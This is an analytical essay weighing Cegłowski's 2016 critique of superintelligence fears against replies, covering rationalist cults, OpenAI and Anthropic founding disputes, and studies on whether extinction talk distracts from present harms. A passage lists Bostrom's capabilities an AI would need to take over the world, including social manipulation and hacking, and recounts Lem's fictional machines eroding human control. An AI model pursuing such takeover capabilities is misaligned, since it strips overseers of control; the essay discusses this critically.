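Cegłowski's complaint about grandiosity is partly about the size of the numbers. In a passage he quotes, Bostrom represents all the happiness of one future life as a teardrop of joy. The drops could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. If each drop is a twentieth of a millilitre, that makes roughly 10<sup>56</sup> lives. Cegłowski thought this was a heavy burden to place on a twenty-year-old developer. It reminded him of communism, under which the authorities excused the lack of basic comforts by saying they had to fix the world first.

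He called it a "parlor trick" to multiply such numbers by tiny probabilities, and the trick works even with far fewer future lives than Bostrom's figure. Suppose a donor can buy malaria nets that are certain to save 1,000 children, or give the same money to a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction would prevent 10<sup>20</sup> future lives, the project saves an average of 10<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or 100 million. That is 100,000 times as many as the nets save, although the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. With 10<sup>56</sup> lives at stake, the project would save more lives on average than the nets if its chance of success were better than one in 10<sup>53</sup>.

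Nobody can estimate chances that small. The project might also cause extinction, perhaps by giving someone a dangerous idea. If the chance of that is 0.9 in a trillion, the project still saves ten million lives on average, but at 1.1 in a trillion it loses ten million. The donor's decision depends on a difference of a fifth of a trillionth. The same money could certainly have bought nets for 1,000 children.

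Gray responds to the charge of grandiosity by discussing whether we live at one of history's turning points, which is a different question. He considers the automation of intellectual labour a strong contender for the next one. He may be right, but people at a real turning point could still fool themselves by multiplying huge numbers by tiny ones.

More directly, most proponents don't think the chance of catastrophe is tiny. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate ended with a median estimate of 20% by 2100, and AI researchers surveyed that year gave a median of 5% to a similar question. Ozy Brennan writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that many members of the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, expect advanced AI to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to stop it.

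At odds like these, the case for reducing the danger doesn't depend on counting future people. Suppose a research programme would remove one twenty-thousandth of the danger, and the same money spent on nets would save 20,000 lives. If the danger is 20%, the programme reduces everyone's chance of dying by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives on average, four times as many as the nets. But if the danger is 0.12%, as the sceptics in the debate thought, the programme saves only 480. The choice therefore depends on an ordinary disagreement about whose estimate is right.

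Small probabilities do return when one person decides what to do. If a thousand researchers share the credit for that programme equally, each has reduced the danger by one part in 100 million. Voters act on chances of about that size, and doing so isn't fanciful when the small number comes from dividing a larger one that people can argue about. The weak point is the claim that research would remove one twenty-thousandth of the danger. That figure is invented, and nobody has measured how much difference alignment research makes. Cegłowski's complaint applies to a proponent who can't defend the number and brings in trillions of future people to make up for it.

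### Batman does the paperwork

Cegłowski thought that such stakes lead to "comic-book ethics", in which a few lone heroes save the world through technology and clever thinking. He said that his industry was full of rich men who think they are Batman, and that none of them wants to be Robin. Gray answered that he wanted many more researchers to work on the problem and didn't care who got the credit. He thought people who joined early might develop a hero complex, but that with luck, in ten years the work would "just feel like normal research".

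Nearly ten years later, Brennan's account suggests that it does for most people. The work of trying to save the world includes paperwork, small code changes and testing different versions of Twitter posts, and Brennan says that most rationalists adjust well to this. But early rationalist writing, including Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, celebrated the lone hero who defies an uncaring world, and some readers still want to do something as grand as the threat they face.

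Cegłowski also said the field "incentivizes crazy", because enthusiasts gain credibility with each other by following an argument to the most outlandish conclusion. He mentioned that Kurzweil, who believes he will never die, had worked at Google for several years. Gray replied that crazier ideas may get more headlines but don't seem to attract more talent or funding. He thought researchers paid more attention to Bostrom than to Kurzweil because Bostrom reasoned more carefully.

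Gray may be right about researchers, but Kurzweil's success elsewhere shows that outlandish ideas can attract money and talent, at least when they are hopeful. Geraci reports that Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and that Congress doubled its spending on nanotechnology after he and others had made their case. In the late 2000s, Kurzweil helped found Singularity University at a NASA site in California, with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

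### Demons at the office

Brennan, who is a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the edges of the community, along with others who remembered its early days. Some of the interviewees were Brennan's friends and former partners, so the interviews were unusually frank, but Brennan was not a detached observer. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and says that some did no harm.

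Leverage Research, for example, began with a theory of how people's goals and beliefs fit together. Its researchers came to think that mental processes, which they called "demons" as a metaphor, could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. Over time, many of the researchers began to take the occult literally. People had to work around somebody's belief in demons even to decide whose turn it was to buy groceries. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

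Academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as secondary to isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader, but most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the main cause in their groups. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously by noticing what a belief implies and acting on it, which is dangerous when the belief is wrong.

Fear of AI contributed mostly by raising the stakes. If humanity is about to die out, it can seem pointless to be a nurse or a novelist, yet many people lack the skills for AI research. Some join any project that might help, while others spend hours trying to fix their own minds so that they can be useful. One interviewee familiar with the group known as the Zizians said that such a story gives every action great meaning, which makes people feel powerful and also obsess over whether they are bad.

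The Zizians are the most notorious case. CBS News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* describes three of them as members of a group of highly intelligent young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. The authorities consider Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, the apparent leader. In early 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that six violent deaths had been linked to the group and that seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial.

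The cases have moved slowly since then. In March LaSota's lawyer argued that she might be unable to understand the proceedings, according to CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026). In June prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged another member with the 2022 killing of her parents, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Barmann's *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering* (2026) reported that the district attorney acknowledged there was no "smoking gun".

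Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, from which the Zizians learned always to escalate when threatened. The man accused of murdering a landlord who was the main witness against several members seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he is guilty, that would suggest the ideas can do harm even without a leader present. But Brennan calls any account of the group's inner life speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

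We can't tell from these cases how often fear of AI leads to disaster. Brennan looked for troubled groups and found about six, but nobody has compared that number with the number in other subcultures of the same size. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". The community also attracts some people who are already mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or estranged from their families. Some of them might have ended up in a different harmful group if they had never heard of AI.

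Brennan's more useful comparison is between groups that took the danger equally seriously. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists. He got out of bed by telling himself that the whole future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. This was plainly grandiose, but he did learn to program, and he now has a job and gives money to charities for AI safety and global health. People at Benton House learned to drive, found work and played games, while members of the groups that went wrong spent up to ten hours at a time discussing each other's motives. Even within Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed saner than the ones that analysed their members' minds.

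Brennan advises rationalists to keep friends outside the community, test their beliefs against reality, and trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is. Brennan tells them to be especially suspicious of reasoning that concludes that hurting people is acceptable, or that one thing is so important that nothing else matters. Cegłowski would have welcomed this advice, but Brennan still credits rationalists with being among the first to warn about AI.

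## Whether the belief leads people to seek power

Most of the troubled groups that Brennan describes hurt mainly their own members. Cegłowski worried more about believers with money and influence. Under the heading "Megalomania", he said that people who expect a machine to take over the world use that expectation to justify taking over first, so that they can fix the world before AI breaks it. He considered AI cosplay, in which believers imitate the machine they fear, the most harmful social effect of the idea, worse than the comic-book ethics of lone heroes.

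### Shadows on a tent

Cegłowski supported the charge of megalomania by quoting Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had recently told President Obama that the young men building AI were more comfortable talking to computers than to people. Ito thought many of them hoped a general AI would save everyone from worrying about "the messy stuff like politics and society". Cegłowski added that such people had noticed the world was not a programming problem, and wanted to turn it into one by designing a God-like machine. Someone with that hope may not want to rule anybody, but he would still be making a very large decision for other people without asking them.

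The cosplay charge rests on a list in Bostrom's book of six things an AI would have to master to take over the world:

- intelligence amplification, or making itself cleverer
- strategizing
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

Cegłowski called this a "quasi-sociopathic checklist" that believers in Silicon Valley themselves seemed to be working through. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator and seemed to him entranced by the idea of reinventing the world from scratch. Altman had teams working on how to reinvent cities and, according to Cegłowski, was secretly trying to swing that year's election. Cegłowski also objected to rationalists who called people they thought ineffective "non-player characters", the video-game term for characters that no player controls.

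He compared all these people to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard with flashlights, who see their own shadows on the side of the tent and think there is a monster outside. The comparison combines the claim that clever, ambitious people picture a superintelligence as a larger version of themselves with the claim that they then copy that picture. If both are true, they would create a feedback loop, as he said.

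The checklist is a poor test of whether the belief leads people to seek power, because a drug company also trains its staff, plans ahead, persuades doctors, does research and makes money. Only hacking would set the cosplayers apart, and the talk's one example of it is a rich American, probably Elon Musk, who had supposedly hired two programmers to hack the simulation we live in.

Gray answered the charge of megalomania by discussing the machine, and repeated his advice that developers should start with limited tasks. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle who would choose the tasks. A machine limited to trading shares could still make its owner extremely powerful if it traded brilliantly.

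In response to Cegłowski's argument about cosplay, Gray agreed that it is dangerous to treat people as pawns or behave unethically for a greater good. But he saw no clear sign that people interested in alignment did this more than other programmers, engineers or mathematicians, though neither he nor Cegłowski had data on engineers' temperaments. His point about Szilárd and nuclear security applied even if people interested in alignment did behave this way more often.

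Cegłowski proposed better science fiction as a cure, especially the work of the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who had lived through war and totalitarian rule and knew the limits of utopian thinking. Gray replied with a passage from Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character describes two hostile powers that build ever larger electronic brains to command their armies. Neither parliament dares to refuse its machine's demands, in case the other side gets ahead, and human control gradually shrinks. Gray granted that Lem may not have agreed with his character. But Lem could not have modeled the machines on technology billionaires in Poland, because there were none there in 1959.

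### Billionaires and black holes

In a BuzzFeed article, the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a claim much like the one about the tent. He argued that billionaires such as Bill Gates and Musk expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they succeeded, and that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Psychologists call this projection, attributing one's own traits to somebody else to avoid thinking about them.

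Scott Alexander replied in 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies and hypothetical AIs both pursue a goal relentlessly and ignore most of what humans care about. Facebook's employees, for example, know that users value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander could not see how this likeness made AI any less dangerous. He noted that nobody concludes fusion power is impossible because a fusion plant would resemble a star in many ways.

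As a psychiatrist, Alexander is reluctant to diagnose projection in patients he doesn't know well. He has seen people hear a patient say that her husband hated their children, decide that she secretly hated them herself, and then be amazed to learn that the husband was abusing the children. He also thinks anyone could invent such explanations for anything. For example, someone could claim that physicists imagined black holes, which absorb everything around them, because star physicists absorb university money that ought to go to the humanities, even though black holes are real.

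Alexander also pointed out that the theory didn't start in Silicon Valley. It came from Bostrom, in Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and philosophers and scientists had accepted it before the tycoons did. This is a strong reply to Chiang's account of where the fear came from. It is a much weaker reply to Cegłowski's charge of cosplay, which is about how the idea affects people in Silicon Valley once they have adopted it.

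Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point. They took Chiang to be writing about capitalism and arguing that companies are already dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. One of them added that if companies interested only in money build the first very powerful AI, their faults become part of the danger. If so, Chiang is closer to the people who warn about AI risk than either side noticed, because economic incentives are one of Gray's five cruxes.

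### A Manhattan Project with five judges

Altman is a good test of the charges because his views are on record. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Like Bostrom, he expected it to be indifferent to humans rather than hate them, much as people are indifferent to the bacteria they wash off their hands. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called for regulation. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* quotes his hope that it would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

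On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology on behalf of the world. A month later he suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world". Altman wrote that the five would decide what that meant where it wasn't obvious, and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

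Cegłowski had not seen these emails when he gave his talk more than a year later, but they closely fit his description of megalomania. Altman gave the danger of AI as a reason to build it, and proposed that five men from the technology industry decide what was good for everyone. In the same emails, though, he also said he wanted safety to be a basic requirement and AI to empower individuals, because he thought a future with widely distributed AI was the safest one.

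Other believers soon attacked this plan. Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open*, reposted by the Future of Life Institute, quotes Altman's prediction that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad one. Alexander complained that people kept asking who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave. In January 2016, when OpenAI was three weeks old, a correspondent sent Musk the essay and warned that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told his colleagues that they could stop sharing the science as they came closer to building AI, as long as everyone benefited from the AI once it was built, and Musk replied, "Yup."

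Musk was afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He wrote the next month that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By 2017 the founders of OpenAI were also afraid of one another. They needed billions of dollars for computers and were planning a company that could raise the money. OpenAI (2024) published its version of the negotiations as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk asked to be chief executive and to hold a majority of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On one call, according to OpenAI, he said he didn't care about the shares personally and just needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

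On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he had worried about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to set up a company that let Musk create one himself. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it related to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

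These emails are better evidence for the charge of megalomania than anything in the talk. They show people who feared a dictatorship arguing over who would own the means to set one up. They also show that this fear led Brockman and Sutskever to turn down a deal they badly wanted. But the parties to a bitter dispute chose which emails to publish, and OpenAI was plainly trying to embarrass Musk. Altman may also have stressed the danger in 2015 because he was recruiting Musk, who was known to fear it.

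Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the mission of benefiting humanity. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury did not decide whether his complaint was justified. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to DW, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

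### Safer than the last company

Just as OpenAI's founders had set up a rival to DeepMind, seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021 (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had clashed personally.

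Anthropic's prospectus for investors warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's reason for building it anyway is that if a careful developer can succeed commercially, its rivals will have to compete on safety, a dynamic the company calls a "race to the top".

Whether this works depends on how much a new competitor speeds everyone up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company's machine has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful company's has a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

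People are also poor judges of whether they are the careful ones. Musk distrusted Hassabis, Brockman and Sutskever distrusted Musk, and Anthropic's founders distrusted the leaders of OpenAI. Now many safety researchers distrust Anthropic. One of them, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The sale raised over $81 billion. The signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges. They call it "not a safe AI company" and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000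 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

Cegłowski could have written the phrase about amassing power, but the signers include Nate Soares of MIRI, who holds the belief that Cegłowski was mocking. Fear of superintelligence had led seven people to found Anthropic, and it had already led Jacob Coxon, an engineer there, to resign in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his complaint that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. On the day of the share sale, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

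Anthropic told Nolan that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. It has also asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported earlier in the year. Either a company that feels trapped in a race or one that is ahead might sincerely want this, so an outsider can't tell from the request which Anthropic is.

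### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried was for a time the most famous donor in effective altruism. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was making money to give it away. His foundation's priorities included the dangers of AI, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic. He also took billions of dollars in customer deposits to prop up his trading firm. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

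In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said that, with some conditions, he would play and keep playing. Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the average is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that any Earth is left is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.12%.

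Cegłowski called this reasoning a parlour trick, and here it came from a man who really was gambling with other people's property. The case is a good argument against letting an expected gain override ordinary honesty, but it is much weaker evidence that fear of superintelligence corrupts people, because neither the game nor the fraud depended on AI. Bernard Madoff's many years of stealing from his clients show that such fraud doesn't require a theory about the future of humanity.

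### Power without bad motives

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, made the most careful version of the charge. He argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. He was not accusing anyone of selfishness, and he said that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power. But outsiders can't see people's motives, and well-meant efforts to gain influence often look exactly like selfish ones.

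Ngo's examples are mostly ordinary activities. The community raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, favors people who share its worries when giving out jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research secret. He thought it did more of this than most advocacy groups, partly because its members care so much about results, feel unusually responsible for what happens, and concentrate on persuading elites.

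He expected the rest of the world to resist, whatever the motives, and some people already had. Journalists had written about AI safety as a kind of conspiracy, and a movement had grown up to speed AI development and publish powerful models openly. In 2016, Cegłowski had predicted a backlash much like this one.

Ngo also described a loop that can occur even in people who don't fantasize about being a machine. Someone who thinks it is his job to make everything go well will try to control other people, because they might spoil his plan. When they resist, he becomes more worried and tries to control them more. Ngo advised people to inform the public, help prevent anyone from gaining too much power, and care more about whether officials are competent than whether they are worried about AI.

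Ngo gave no figures for his comparison with other advocacy groups, and some readers wanted to see a comparison with the climate movement. Others thought the argument odd coming from an employee of OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any charity. Ngo had written that the AI companies were strongly power-seeking too, but he considered that common knowledge.

### Companies that weren't afraid

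Testing whether the belief makes people seek power would require comparing believers with similar people who don't share it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, is an obvious candidate for the second group. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and told software developers to "choose hope over fear", but his company was still competing with OpenAI for researchers. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes a note from that year in which Brockman wrote that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered a member of OpenAI's founding team about $1.25 million a year.

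Ten years later, the company, now called Meta, had behaved much like those whose founders feared superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain dangers. No company scored better than C− for its preparations against an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its standards are disputed. Mistral, a French company that lets customers download and modify its models, said in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) that the index penalised this approach, and that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

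Money and competition are enough to make people race to build advanced AI, even if they don't fear it. Fear doesn't reliably prevent racing either. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI must not join a race to the last minute, but OpenAI has been in such a race for years.

The belief may still affect which field ambitious people enter. Suppose that 1,000 programmers fear superintelligence and 9,000 don't, and that 5% of each group, or 50 believers and 450 others, are extremely ambitious. If 40 of the ambitious believers go into AI because they think it will decide the future, and 40 of the others do so because it pays well, half the ambitious people in AI will be believers. The belief has made no one more ambitious in this example, but someone who knew that only a tenth of programmers held it might conclude that it makes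 people hungry for power. The belief may have drawn Altman to AI without making him more ambitious, since he already ran the best-known start-up investor in Silicon Valley when he wrote to Musk.

A proper test would follow people from before they took the danger seriously until some years afterwards, and compare them with colleagues who never did. Nobody seems to have done this, so the best evidence is still the careers of a few famous people.

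Even a clear result would not show whether superintelligence is dangerous, because facts about believers usually don't show whether their belief is true. But it would matter a great deal to what people should do. Cegłowski's complaint about power is more serious if he was wrong about the danger. If the danger is real, and fear of it brought extra competitors into the race, the people who were most afraid have left everyone less time to prepare. If the danger is imaginary, the belief has helped some ambitious people gain money and influence that many of them would have pursued anyway.

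## Whether fear of superintelligence draws attention from present harms

Near the end of his talk, Cegłowski said that surveillance had become an ordinary part of life. He said the technology industry had built "a very powerful system of social control" and that the people running it were "distracted by a crazy idea", superintelligence. He quoted John Rich: "If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains ..."

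Cegłowski complained that tech leaders who worry about superintelligence neglect the harm their products do now, and that the hope of building it gives them a reason to collect even more data about everyone. He thought the neglect went beyond software. He lived in California, which he said had the highest poverty rate in the United States, and he saw his rich industry doing nothing for the poor people around it.

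### Microphones in the house

Cegłowski's complaint about data started from AI developers' reliance on huge collections of it in 2016. Google was launching Google Home, a speaker that listens for spoken commands, and he expected companies to pool the recordings and train networks that would listen even better. He argued that anyone who thought this would lead to true AI would want as much data as possible, "in as raw a form as possible", and therefore as much surveillance as possible.

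Gray replied that this "seems unrelated to AI alignment". He agreed that developers should make it a priority to get data ethically, not just quickly. But he didn't see why someone's views on the ethics of collecting data should depend on whether they think machines will one day be cleverer than people.

Cegłowski and Gray were thinking of different believers in superintelligence. Someone who thinks that more data will produce a superintelligence has a reason to collect more if they want one, and less if they fear it. Cegłowski's complaint therefore fits enthusiasts better than the worried people Gray was defending. But a founder who is afraid and builds the machine anyway, to stop a rival getting there first, needs as much data as any enthusiast.

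It is also hard to say how much belief in AI added to the collection of personal data. Google and Facebook were already gathering it to sell advertising, as Cegłowski had complained in earlier talks. To show that the belief made things worse, he would have needed to find data that a company kept for AI and would otherwise have thrown away.

### The argument in premises

Gray's answer to the complaint about neglect was that attention to one danger of AI would probably draw attention to related ones. He gave no evidence for this, and Cegłowski had given none for the opposite. The argument became much more common in 2023, when prominent AI researchers began to warn the public about extinction and critics answered that AI was already doing harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of it from the press and put them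 into premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians to aim their bills at AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.
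3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the real harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues find the claims about effects largely unsupported. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT both excited investors and frightened other people. Executives also dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down the dangers of their products.

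They also found little sign that companies or politicians were ignoring present problems. Google took an image generator offline in early 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems that year, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Talking about extinction to avoid regulation would also be risky for a company, because frightened politicians might regulate it more.

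Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because one cause can sometimes gain attention or money without another losing any. But they admit there may be some trade-offs. For example, a team worried about prejudiced software might spend its time removing biased and abusive text from the training data, which a team worried about a hostile superintelligence might consider useless.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. It is less convincing about politics, where it depends on a few examples, and one of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. One of the examples is also out of date. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. According to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration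 began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election because it saw them as barriers to innovation. That is a setback for people who want rules about present harms, but it came from a wish for faster growth and had nothing to do with fear of superintelligence.

Companies can also find the distraction argument useful. Nick Clegg made it when he was president of global affairs at Meta. He said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta makes its money by using personal data to sell advertising, so it is one of the companies Cegłowski thought people should watch.

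### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence about attention and money from a check that Erich Grunewald made in late 2023. The check is now dated, but few people have tried anything similar. Warnings about extinction had suddenly become prominent that spring, so Grunewald could compare the months before and after. He works on AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

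Campaigners against present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the warnings as before. Grunewald also used a simple statistical model to estimate how Google searches for existential risk affected searches for other subjects. A typical rise in searches for existential risk (one standard deviation) went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

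Funding for work on present harms had not stopped either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. Grunewald did find some evidence that existential risk was drawing attention from present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk.

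A few months is a short time in which to look for changes in foundations' grants, since foundations may decide on a grant long before they announce it. ChatGPT had made every subject connected with AI more popular, so attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Grunewald came to think that the dispute was a poor substitute for arguing about the size of the risks. Someone who is sure that machines will never threaten humanity will regard any time spent on the threat as wasted, regardless of how many followers or grants the people working on present harms gain.

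### Five headlines

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes Cegłowski's complaint in stronger terms. It calls talk of existential risk an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. It also predicts that the public will accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of avoiding an apocalypse.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Everyone in Studies 1 and 3 was American, and half the people in Study 2 were British. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present dangers such as discrimination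 and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be. The table gives the change in the average rating after people read the existential headlines. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of predictions they tested.

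| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. If none had been true, three or four would still have passed the usual 5% test by chance.

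The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of a catastrophe. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the distraction argument, but it narrowly failed the corrected test, and Study 3, which had more people, found a small rise. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence for Gray's more hopeful claim, that fear of one danger spreads to others, is also weak. Study 1 found that the existential headlines made people think AI more capable of present harms, but in Study 3 the effect was smaller and didn't pass the corrected test.

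Participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems. This is more cautious than the article's title and fits the results better, because five headlines are limited exposure and ratings don't measure attention. Someone can rate two dangers equally high and still spend all their time on one.

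### What would make people sign a petition

The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes closer to measuring what people would do. The paper aims to build public demand for rules against every kind of AI risk, including extinction, and the test was meant to find which messages would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. It was run in the United States in October 2025 and used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages chosen at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw a typical message three or four times.

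Concerns about jobs and children ranked above existential risk, which came last of six overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Google searches suggest similar priorities. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

The test forced people to choose between messages, so it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone care less about jobs. But if warnings of extinction hardly move the public, they probably don't draw much attention away from other issues. The paper concludes that campaigners should start with harms people can easily imagine, in the hope that laws passed because of those harms, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits, would later help against catastrophic risks too. This reverses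 Gray's idea, since concern about present harms would help people who worry about future ones. The paper acknowledges that this may not work, because politicians might stop at something easy, such as an age limit for chatbots.

### The people who run the system

Cegłowski was talking about the people who run the technology industry, some of whom had been thinking about superintelligence for years, rather than survey respondents. A chief executive could be badly distracted while the public remained as worried about jobs as ever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

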